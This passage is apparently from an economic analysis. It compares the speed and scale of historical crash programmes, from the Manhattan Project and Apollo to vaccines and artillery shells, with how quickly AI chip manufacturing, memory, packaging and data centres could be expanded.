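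The project was also small compared with other weapons programmes. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, it cost about $20 billion in 1996 prices up to August 1945, while the army spent $64 billion on tanks. At its peak in June 1944 it employed 125,310 people, about 0.2 percent of the labour force. The timing probably helped as well, because Oak Ridge and Hanford, the main production sites, needed most of their building workers in 1943 and 1944, when construction of arms plants elsewhere in the country was winding down.

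Even so, the project struggled to keep its workers. Average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20 percent at Hanford, in the desert of Washington state, and 17 percent at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Wellerstein estimates that the project had to employ about 485,000 people by August 1945, nearly four for every job at the peak, so much of the recruiting only replaced people who had left.

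### Building before the designs were ready

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 percent of the project's spending went to plants for making the explosive material, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from uranium. In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering three ways of separating uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnets) and reactors for making plutonium. They could not pick a clear favourite, so they recommended pushing all four methods toward full production, according to an official Department of Energy history (2010).

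General Leslie Groves, who took command in September 1942, told scientists that a wrong decision was better than none and that time mattered more than money. The project abandoned centrifuges in November because the test machines kept shaking apart. For the other uranium methods, Groves skipped the pilot plants that normally come between the laboratory and the factory.

| Plant | What it did | Building began | First useful running | Months |
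|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Trial reactor for plutonium | February 1943 | November 1943 | 9 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | February 1943 | February 1944 | 12 |
| B reactor, Hanford | Plutonium production | August 1943 | September 1944 | 13 |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | September 1943 | Early 1945 | About 18 |

Rushing the construction of Y-12 led to faults and delays. Groves wanted the first section running by July 1943, less than five months after ground-breaking. When it started that autumn, its tanks leaked, its welds failed and rust in the cooling oil shorted out its magnets. Groves shut it down in December, and the first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

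At Hanford, the B reactor started on 27 September 1944 and shut down the next day because a by-product, xenon, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had built in many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, so they could load extra uranium to make up for the neutrons lost to xenon. Without the extra tubes, the plutonium would probably have come months later.

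By the middle of 1944 every method was in trouble, but the parallel approach had an unplanned benefit, because rival methods could become stages of one process. The navy had been testing another way of separating uranium, thermal diffusion, in a plant with 100 columns. Groves ordered a copy with 2,142 columns and gave the contractor ninety days to build it. Construction took longer, but the plant cost less than $16 million, under 1 percent of the project's budget. Engineers then fed slightly enriched uranium from the two diffusion plants into Y-12, which completed the enrichment.

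This way of working needs a sponsor who will accept almost any cost. The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and its final cost was $2.2 billion. Leaders in Congress approved the money in February 1944 without knowing what it was for.

### Priority for a small claimant

Within two days of taking command, Groves obtained a higher priority rating for the project's materials. Epoch AI notes that the project could use the AAA rating to force suppliers to serve it ahead of others. Priority ratings broke down in the wider war economy, but the project's worked because it needed so little. When the Y-12 magnets needed more copper than the army could spare, the project borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the coils.

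A high priority rating did not guarantee supplies. Shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators kept delaying Y-12, and a lack of workers and finished drawings forced DuPont to stop work on Hanford's chemical plants in the summer of 1943.

Accounts of the Manhattan Project's electricity use show how easily its size can be exaggerated. According to the Department of Energy history, Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of all the power produced in the country. The physicist Cameron Reed's study of the electricity records, cited by Wellerstein, found a share of about 0.9 percent. Reed's figure is much more believable, because one-seventh would have been more than twice the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency that supplied the site.

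### Apollo's slower climb

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and President Kennedy asked whether the United States could win a race to the moon. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA could quickly say yes because it had been studying a moon landing since 1959. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives how much Congress granted NASA each fiscal year, and OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* gives how much NASA spent.

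| Fiscal year | Granted | Spent | Spending as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | – | – |
| 1962 | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.2% |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 0.4% |
| 1964 | $5.1 billion | $4.2 billion | 0.6% |
| 1965 | $5.3 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 1966 | $5.2 billion | $5.9 billion | 0.8% |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 0.6% |

Published figures for Apollo's peak share of GDP differ because they count different spending. The commonly quoted 0.8 percent covers all of NASA, including weather satellites, science probes and aircraft research. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo itself at $3.0 billion in 1966, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

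That lower figure probably leaves out some of the programme's overheads. The Planetary Society puts the whole of Apollo at $25.8 billion, including ground facilities, salaries and other shared costs, which is a third more than the $19.4 billion the Congressional Research Service reports. Raising the 1966 figure by a third gives about 0.5 percent of output, so Apollo at its peak took 0.4 to 0.5 percent, about the same share as the Manhattan Project.

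Congress roughly doubled NASA's budget two years in a row, and then growth slowed sharply. Spending lagged the budget by about a year because contractors had to hire people before they could use the money. The Apollo programme came to employ more than 400,000 people, most at private companies. Its spending peaked five years after Kennedy's decision and three years before the first landing, whereas the Manhattan Project's spending peaked within about two years of the army joining.

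The Planetary Society argues that early funding kept Apollo on schedule. Apollo got its money while the hard engineering problems were still unsolved, unlike most later NASA programmes. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 prices, against roughly $105 billion at the comparable milestone for Artemis, the current programme to return to the moon. Artemis began in 2017 and has already taken longer than Apollo.

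### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply. The country had been using more than 700,000 tons a year for products such as truck tyres and gas masks. Its factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, mostly special grades for uses such as fuel hoses. The table gives approximate output in thousands of long tons.

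| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | 8 | 22 (×2.7) | 232 (×10) | 763 (×3.3) | 820 (×1.1) |

The United States replaced all of its lost rubber supply in about two years. The government paid around $700 million for 51 plants, roughly 0.2 percent of GDP a year in 1942 and 1943, and leased them to rubber, oil and chemical companies under the same kind of arrangement it used for aircraft factories. Within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, the companies agreed to share patents, and by the spring of 1942 they had settled on a single recipe, so they all made the same rubber.

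The new industry made a type of rubber that German chemists had developed around 1930. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to it. The difficulty was getting enough butadiene, the main ingredient. Oil companies could make it from petroleum, but they needed much of the same equipment to make aviation fuel. Senators from farm states wanted it made from grain alcohol, which was more expensive.

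The government built plants to make butadiene from both alcohol and petroleum. The alcohol plants were ready sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944, and then the petroleum plants became the main source. As with uranium, the less elegant method mattered because it was available earlier.

### The programmes people forget

Looking only at famous successes exaggerates what a crash programme can do. Scientists in Germany discovered fission, and fear of a German bomb drove the American project. But German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and their project remained a set of laboratories. It cost about 8 million marks, or roughly $2 million, a thousandth of the American figure. Wellerstein thinks this small scale matters more than whether the physicist Werner Heisenberg understood the theory, because Germany never began the industrial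 work.

The Soviet Union began its industrial effort two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin created a special committee to build a bomb. Spies at Los Alamos had already supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium design. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years later, in August 1949. The United States had taken about two years and seven months from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale construction to its first test, without knowing whether a bomb would work.

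Designing the bombs had been a small part of the American effort, so stealing the design saved the Soviet Union less time than one might expect. Soviet planners still had to find uranium ore, build reactors and train operators in a country wrecked by war. Wellerstein mentions estimates that their project employed about 600,000 people in all, a share of the population similar to the American share. In 1945, American advisers had guessed that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production plants.

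Some programmes failed altogether. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the American government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to fund large plants that would turn coal and shale into fuel. It closed in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an early attempt to build human-like machine intelligence. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, judge that DARPA misread how close the field was to that goal.

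### Vaccines in 2020

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for a Covid-19 vaccine, shows that a rich country can still expand a crash programme quickly. The government announced it in May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to roughly $18 billion by the autumn, a little under 0.1 percent of GDP.

Officials backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing during the trials, so doses of any vaccine that failed would be wasted. Pfizer turned down development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order for its first 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, seven months after the programme was announced. The process had usually taken many years.

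Manufacturing was slower than the science. The Government Accountability Office reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million goal. Deliveries passed 300 million around the end of April, three months late. Pfizer and Moderna supplied nearly all of them. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine arrived in February, but contamination at a contractor's plant ruined about 15 million doses. The other three vaccines were not authorised in the United States in 2021.

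The government also gave vaccine makers priority over other customers, using a law descended from the wartime priority ratings. Even a programme this small displaced other production. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics had to interrupt supplies of its drug for an eye disease because its contractor needed the production line for vaccines.

### Artillery shells since 2022

Artillery shells look easier to make than vaccines, because factories have made them for over a century. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 shells a month in 155 mm, the standard calibre for NATO's heavy guns. Ukraine sometimes fired that many in two or three days. The US Army raised its target repeatedly, and by early 2024 it aimed to make 100,000 a month by the end of 2025.

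US production of 155mm artillery shells nearly tripled in two and a half years, reaching about 28,000 a month in October 2023 and 40,000 in September 2024. It was still around 40,000 in the middle of 2025, and the Army had moved its goal of 100,000 a month into 2026.

At roughly $3,000 a round, making 100,000 artillery shells a month would cost $3.6 billion a year, about 0.01 percent of US GDP, so cost does not explain the slow growth in output. Each round needs a steel body, an explosive filling, a fuze and a propellant charge, and several of these had only one or two suppliers. Most of the steel bodies came from two old plants in Pennsylvania. A new plant in Texas opened in May 2024, but its unfamiliar machinery took longer than planned to bring into production.

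Explosives were a worse bottleneck because the United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s and bought it abroad, much of it from Poland. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky only in November 2024 and expected to finish it around 2028. For decades the Army had bought shells in small yearly batches, so companies had no reason to keep spare capacity. Many would not expand until Congress allowed multiyear contracts.

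NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery rounds a month, nearly three times as many as the United States and Europe together. Russia had kept Soviet-era plants open, often at a loss, so it could add shifts instead of building new ones.

### Russia's war economy

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that Russian military spending rose from 3.6 percent of GDP in 2021 to 4.7 percent in 2022, 5.9 percent in 2023 and 7.1 percent in 2024. That is about 1.2 points a year, as fast as the big American technology companies' capital spending is rising in 2026. British military spending rose by 29 points in 1940.

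Russia ran into limits even at this pace. By the end of 2024, unemployment was below 2.5 percent, inflation was above 9 percent and the central bank's interest rate was 21 percent. Government plans for 2025 implied military spending of about 7.2 percent of GDP, hardly more than the year before, and the draft budget for 2026 slightly reduced the main defence item. Russia also had an advantage that most countries would lack, since a large share of the tanks it sent to the front were refurbished Soviet ones.

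A modern economy can devote more than Russia's 7 percent of GDP to its military. The Russian government tried to keep civilian life fairly normal, and after one unpopular call-up in 2022 it attracted soldiers with large payments instead of drafting more. Ukraine, fighting for survival, raised military spending from under 4 percent of GDP in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2022 and 37 percent in 2023, by SIPRI's estimates. Foreign aid covered much of the government's other spending. Ukraine's economy also shrank by nearly a third in 2022, which raised the military share of GDP, as a shrinking economy had in the Soviet Union in 1942. Still, the increase was comparable in speed to those of the Second World War.

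### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Setting the programmes beside AI makes the difference in scale plain.

| Programme | Peak share of US GDP | Growth in its fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (spending) | 0.4% | ×21 |
| Synthetic rubber (output) | about 0.2% | ×10 |
| NASA in the Apollo years (spending) | 0.8% | ×2 |
| 155 mm shells (output) | about 0.01% | about ×1.5 |
| Five technology companies (capex, 2026) | 2.5% | ×2 |

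Starting small made rapid growth possible but did not guarantee it, as shell production shows. The bomb and rubber programmes could also call on experienced companies. DuPont, Westinghouse and General Electric all worked on the Manhattan Project and could reassign engineers and workshops from other jobs. AI also has capable suppliers, including Nvidia and TSMC, but AI is already their main business and they are already expanding to serve it, so they have less capacity left to redirect.

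Advance purchase commitments mattered in nearly every programme that grew fast. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the moon landing, so demand was assured. Long leases and cloud contracts play a similar role for AI, but they are weaker guarantees because tenants can leave and investors can lose confidence. A government that wanted to speed up AI further could guarantee purchases, as governments did for vaccines.

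AI development also uses some parallel methods. Several developers are training competing models, and Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's. But TSMC makes most of the leading designs, so a failure there would affect all of those chips. Groves's methods used different plants and machinery, so trouble at one did not stop the others.

The clear goals of the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed are harder to match in AI. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb, and Warp Speed's progress could be measured in doses. The Congressional Research Service contrasts goals this clear with those of federal energy research since the 1970s, which was supposed to deliver cheap, clean and secure energy at once and had to satisfy commercial buyers. "Advance AI" is closer to the energy case. A government could set a measurable target for computing capacity, but it might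 hit the target and still not get the abilities it wanted.

Levin and Maas add that before any of these conditions matter, the problem must be divisible into parts that many people can work on at once. They argue that the United States would probably not have had a bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 4 or 40 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, because nobody yet knew what to build. By 1942 physicists could list the tasks, and money could speed up each one.

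In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached this stage, partly because no AI developer then had funding of even a few billion dollars a year. They considered an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $80 billion a year, to be beyond private companies. Four American companies now expect to make about nine times that much in capital expenditure in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. By Levin and Maas's test, investors now believe that money buys progress. DARPA believed the same in 1983 and was wrong, but it had no products with billions of dollars in sales to support the belief.

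## How fast can chip production be switched to AI and expanded?

A country that wants more AI computing needs more AI chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. Switching factories from other kinds of chip can raise output within months, but only up to a low limit. Building new factories takes years.

### What goes into an AI chip

The logic die is the piece of silicon in an AI chip that does the arithmetic. A manufacturer prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from the 3- and 5-nanometre generations of this process, which also make processors for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's wafers at this level, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

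The die also needs more data per second than ordinary memory can deliver. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it from stacks of memory chips placed right beside the die. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and the American company Micron is the only other large supplier.

The last step, advanced packaging, mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. TSMC does most of this work too, with a process called CoWoS.

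Factories make the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging starts about 8 weeks before. So if every phone chip line in Taiwan switched to AI chips tomorrow, the first extra chips would ship about four months later.

The parts in AI chips are cheap compared with what buyers pay for AI, so the largest designers of these chips can afford to pay far more for scarce parts than a phone maker can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. Memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

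### Switching factories to AI

How much more chip production can switch to AI depends on how much of each part's supply AI chips already use. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 cover the same four designers.

| Part | World supply | Share used for AI chips | Most that AI use could rise by taking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% | ×8 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about $32 billion | over 90% | ×1.1 |
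| Advanced packaging | about 600,000 wafers | over 90% | ×1.1 |

Every AI chip needs all of these parts, so the smallest number in the last column sets the limit. Outbidding every other customer would have raised AI chip output by only about a tenth in 2025. Chinese companies and smaller designers also make AI chips, so the actual increase would have been even smaller.

Logic wafers are the easy part of switching chip production to AI. A factory that prints phone processors can print AI dies on the same machines once it has the right masks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design. TSMC also converts equipment from one chip generation to another, and has been moving 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production.

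A chip has to be designed for a particular manufacturing process. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that customers need two or three years to design a product for a new process and another one or two to reach full production (TSMC (2026)). A factory can therefore switch quickly only to AI chips already designed for its process.

TSMC also doesn't sell its capacity to the highest bidder. In July, Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price rises because some customers would not survive them (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC works out with its customers how to divide wafers between AI chips and ordinary processors. AI data centres also need many ordinary processors and networking chips, so some of the wafers that look available for conversion already serve AI.

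Memory makers can also switch production to AI, because HBM starts out as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. But Micron has told investors that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to hold the same amount of data. Each AI chip has also been using more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its earlier H200, so the world needs about twice the HBM supply to make the same number of chips.

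Export controls have already redirected the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) once. Chinese buyers took a large part of the world's HBM in 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. New American export rules then blocked most of those sales, and the four American chip designers took nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025. Governments can't repeat this shift, because nobody outside the AI industry now buys much HBM.

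The packaging that AI chips need is the hardest part of production to convert, because few other products used it, but TSMC has expanded it fast. According to Epoch AI, monthly capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC has also been cutting back its oldest wafer lines to free resources for more valuable work.

### Who goes without

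The switch to AI memory has made ordinary memory scarce. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), an account of the equipment maker ASML's July results, reports that tight DRAM supply pushed up the prices of both ordinary memory and HBM, and that memory makers responded by ordering far more machines. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86 percent, which means that memory costing $14 to make sells for $100.

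Phone and computer makers have to absorb those prices or pass them on. In January Wei expected almost no growth in the number of phones and PCs sold in 2026. By July TSMC was reporting that more expensive components were hurting consumer products, especially cheap ones, and it repeated the warning in October when discussing its plans for 2027. Makers of expensive phones have coped better because memory makes up a smaller share of the price.

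Higher prices are shifting memory from buyers of cheap phones to AI developers, without a government order like the 1942 ban on new cars. Most of those buyers probably don't know this is happening. Governments avoid an unpopular decision, but the cost falls most heavily on people with less money.

### Building new factories

Little more memory and packaging capacity can be switched to AI, so further growth depends on new factories. TSMC says a factory takes two to three years to build. Wei told investors that the company's 2026 capital budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with the main effect coming in 2028 and 2029.

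TSMC says that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. The technologies that will be in mass production in 2029 are therefore already in development. A newcomer would need longer, so a government that announced a new national chip company today would probably get no advanced chips from it before the 2030s.

Each new factory also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They cost up to $300 million each, and the German firm Zeiss is the key supplier, according to an April 2026 news report reposted on SemiWiki. ASML also makes simpler deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which factories need for a chip's other layers.

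ASML's plans are the best guide to how fast the industry can grow, because no factory can make advanced chips without its machines. In July, ASML (2026) expected to be able to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts these plans into the machine numbers below. The factory dates below are the ones TSMC gave in October, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*.

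| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines ASML can build | 65 | 85 | 110 (under study) |
| Advanced DUV machines ASML can build | 130 | 170 | 220 (under study) |
| New TSMC 3-nanometre factories starting production | – | Tainan, Arizona | Tainan (another), Japan |

TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. It has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans to build 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

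That is a big change of pace for TSMC, whose total capacity has historically grown 5 to 9 percent a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, about double the $29.8 billion it spent in 2024. But a dollar buys less capacity than it used to, because each generation of chips needs more expensive tools and more steps. TSMC says the same wafer capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3.

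ASML's machine output would rise about 2.4-fold between 2025 and 2028 if it carries out the whole plan, whereas American machine-tool output rose about 6.5-fold in the three years to 1942. The machine-tool firms had many competitors and could bring in ordinary engineering workshops, while ASML depends on a few specialists such as Zeiss.

Optics, not money, limit ASML's output. At $300 million each, all 110 machines in 2028 would cost $33 billion, or about 0.1 percent of American GDP. A government could easily pay twice that, but it would still have to wait for the optics. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that under the July plan ASML meant to reach its targets without new clean rooms, which left some room to expand faster. By October, the company was looking for ways to go beyond the capacity it had announced, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip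 supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

A shortage of trained people may be another limit, although the evidence is thin. An analyst at Arete Research told Wei in January that TSMC was finding it hard to develop enough engineers in Taiwan and the United States. Wei answered by talking about factories and productivity and did not address the point. He did say he was worried about electricity for TSMC's own factories in Taiwan.

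### Why manufacturers hold back

Chipmakers could have started more factories earlier, but doing so was financially risky. Almost all of a chip factory's cost comes before it sells anything, and an idle factory costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it, and that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

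TSMC discounts the total of its customers' forecasts, because several AI companies may each plan to win the same market, and each has an interest in securing more chips than its rivals. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also checks how far along its customers' data centres are, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

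American manufacturers did much the same in 1940, when they refused to build arms plants that might stand empty after the war. The government solved this by owning the plants itself. Some AI companies are trying something similar with private money. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even the EUV machines to equip them. A government that wanted faster growth could make the same offer to ASML, Zeiss and the memory makers, and would bear the loss if demand collapsed.

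The difficulty is that a guarantee given at the end of 2026 would mostly affect output from 2029 onward. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC had already raised that budget in July, and it expects to spend much more over the next three years than over the last three.

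### How many times could output rise?

A rough calculation shows how conversion and new factories combine. It measures output in silicon and memory. Computing power would rise faster than these figures because newer designs do more arithmetic with the same amount of silicon.

AI chips used about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025. That share has probably since reached about 15 percent, because TSMC's AI chip revenue is growing faster than its total revenue. TSMC expected its AI chip revenue to grow by nearly 60 percent a year, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that growth was running above that. The company's total revenue will grow by 44 percent in 2026.

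**Within one year.** Suppose that the developers got top priority at the start of 2027.

1. Taking the last HBM and packaging capacity from other buyers adds about a tenth.
2. Memory makers convert more ordinary lines to HBM. The world HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion in 2025, or 1.9-fold, though higher prices explain part of that.
3. TSMC adds packaging lines at the 2025 rate, which was also about 1.9-fold.
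4. AI chips then need up to 29 percent of advanced wafers instead of 15. Other buyers would lose about a sixth of theirs.

AI chip output would rise by a factor of at most 1.9. Steps 2 and 3 go beyond conversion, since packaging lines are new equipment, but they can be done within a year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a more cautious factor of about 1.65. Dean assumed that HBM and packaging would each double every year, then subtracted a sixth because newer products are harder to make. With strict conversion and no new lines, output would rise by the factor of 1.1 from step 1.

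Between 2026 and 2029, the number of wafers going to AI chips could grow about 6-fold if total wafer output rises in step with the number of EUV machines and AI's share goes from 15 to 50 percent. ASML had delivered roughly 300 of these machines by the end of 2025. If a machine starts producing the year after delivery, factories would have 300 at work in 2026 and 560 in 2029, after adding 65, 85 and 110 over the three years, which is a 1.9-fold rise.

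HBM and packaging growing by 1.65 to 1.9 a year would rise between 4.5- and 6.9-fold over the same period.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers for AI | ×1.9 (share rises to 29%) | ×6 (share rises to 50%) |
| High-bandwidth memory | ×1.65–1.9 | ×4.5–6.9 |
| Advanced packaging | ×1.65–1.9 | ×4.5–6.9 |
| AI chips | ×1.65–1.9 | ×4.5–6 |

Memory is the least certain part of this estimate. If HBM now takes a fifth of the world's memory wafers, a 4.5-fold rise in HBM production would need nine-tenths of today's memory production, leaving almost nothing for phones, cars and ordinary servers. Memory makers would also have to build many new factories, and they would compete with TSMC for ASML's machines. The wafer figure assumes that their share of the machines doesn't grow, and it ignores that newer chips need more passes through an EUV machine.

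If AI chip output grows as fast as TSMC forecast in January that its AI chip revenue would, it will roughly quadruple in three years without any government priority. On these numbers, a national push would raise output by 2029 to at most about 50% above that level, mostly by taking wafers from other buyers.

Chip factories can switch from one chip to another faster than Ford learned to build bombers. But only the advanced chip industry can be converted to AI, because factories outside it cannot make chips, and by 2026 AI was already using most of that industry's memory and packaging. The American government had far more to convert in 1942, when carmakers and many other engineering firms could switch to weapons.

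### Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea

A war over Taiwan would stop this growth almost at once. The world would lose most of its advanced wafers, nearly all of its advanced packaging, and the half-finished chips in the factories. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but the total would slowly shrink as they wore out.

TSMC's factories in Arizona would be a partial backup. The first has been producing in volume since late 2024, and the second should start in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will eventually be in Arizona. But in January 2026 it was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant there. Without that plant, another company, such as Intel, would have to package the wafers made in Arizona. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because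 TSMC cannot meet demand.

A war in Korea would have almost the same effect on AI chips, even if Taiwan were untouched, because no AI chip works without memory. Dean puts SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about 60 percent, and Samsung supplies much of the rest. Micron would be the only large supplier left, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

The closest precedent is natural rubber, which the United States replaced with synthetic rubber within about two years of losing its supply. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the plants were cheap compared with chip factories. Replacing TSMC would mean building many factories at tens of billions of dollars each, buying EUV machines that ASML has promised to other customers, and training engineers in a process that TSMC took decades to master. Three years would be optimistic, and five or more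 seems more likely.

The dependence on Taiwan will last beyond the current expansion, since TSMC plans more than twice as many new factories there as abroad. Building outside Taiwan would also slow the expansion. Wei said in January that most of the new capacity was going to Taiwan because the company could progress best there, and factories abroad have higher costs. A country that wanted the most chips by 2029 would want TSMC to build in Taiwan, even though a war could then destroy more of its capacity.

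### Are chips the binding limit?

The strongest claim that chips are the bottleneck comes from the big cloud companies that buy them. Wei asked them in January whether a power shortage might hold them back. They told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the real constraint.

Customers who want more chips have every reason to tell TSMC that demand is strong. But TSMC loses a great deal of money if it believes them and they are wrong, and it has sent its own teams to inspect data centres and power supplies in the United States. In October, after allowing for electricity and customers' finances, it still expected demand to exceed supply, and supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reports. Chip shares across Asia were falling that day on fears that the AI boom would slow.

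Observers disagree about which input to AI chips is scarcest. Dean argued in April 2025 that wafers would not limit AI before the end of 2027. AI chips had used at most 3 percent of the relevant TSMC lines in 2023, and some of those lines were running at 70 percent of capacity. He expected packaging and HBM to limit chip output until then, and wafers to slow its growth afterwards from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

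Epoch AI's figures for 2025 support him on packaging and memory, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. He seems to have been too optimistic about wafers. By 2026 the idle lines had filled up and TSMC was calling its advanced capacity very tight, although AI still used only a small part of that capacity. AI developers can now get more wafers only by taking them from other customers.

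One memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, against about 68 percent at TSMC, suggests that buyers are bidding harder for memory and that it is the tighter constraint. This is weak evidence, because TSMC deliberately keeps its prices below what a shortage would allow. Packaging is also still a constraint. Wei said in July that it was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, a year after Epoch AI's data showed the shortage easing.

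Others doubt that chips are the main limit. In July, an analyst at JPMorgan asked Wei whether finished chips might have to wait for data centres and power. Wei answered that his staff were checking buildings, locations and racks to prevent this. Some buyers are already short of buildings. Microsoft, for example, lowered its spending forecast because of late data centre deliveries.

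## How fast can data centres and electricity be added?

A finished chip can't be used until it is in a building with power and cooling. American builders can complete a large data centre in one to two years. New power plants and grid connections often take five years, so the fastest builders have avoided waiting for them.

### The parts of a one-gigawatt campus

A campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses take about a sixth of the power. The rest could run about 5,900 racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's recent chips. Each rack draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional one, so many older data centres cannot house these racks without major rebuilding.

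The waits in the table come mainly from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* and *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $28 billion | 6 months or more |
| Buildings and cooling | $11 billion | 1–2 years, longer for the largest sites |
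| Substations and grid connection | $2 billion | several years |
| Large transformers | part of the grid connection | over 2 years on average, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | extra | 2–3 years or more |

Some of these steps can overlap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 24 months to go from approval to running its first chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out the time spent finding land and getting the first permits, which companies rarely disclose.

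In the same paper's financial model of a 100-megawatt American site, a one-year delay costs the developer about $550 million of the site's lifetime value, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices double.

### What the quickest sites skipped

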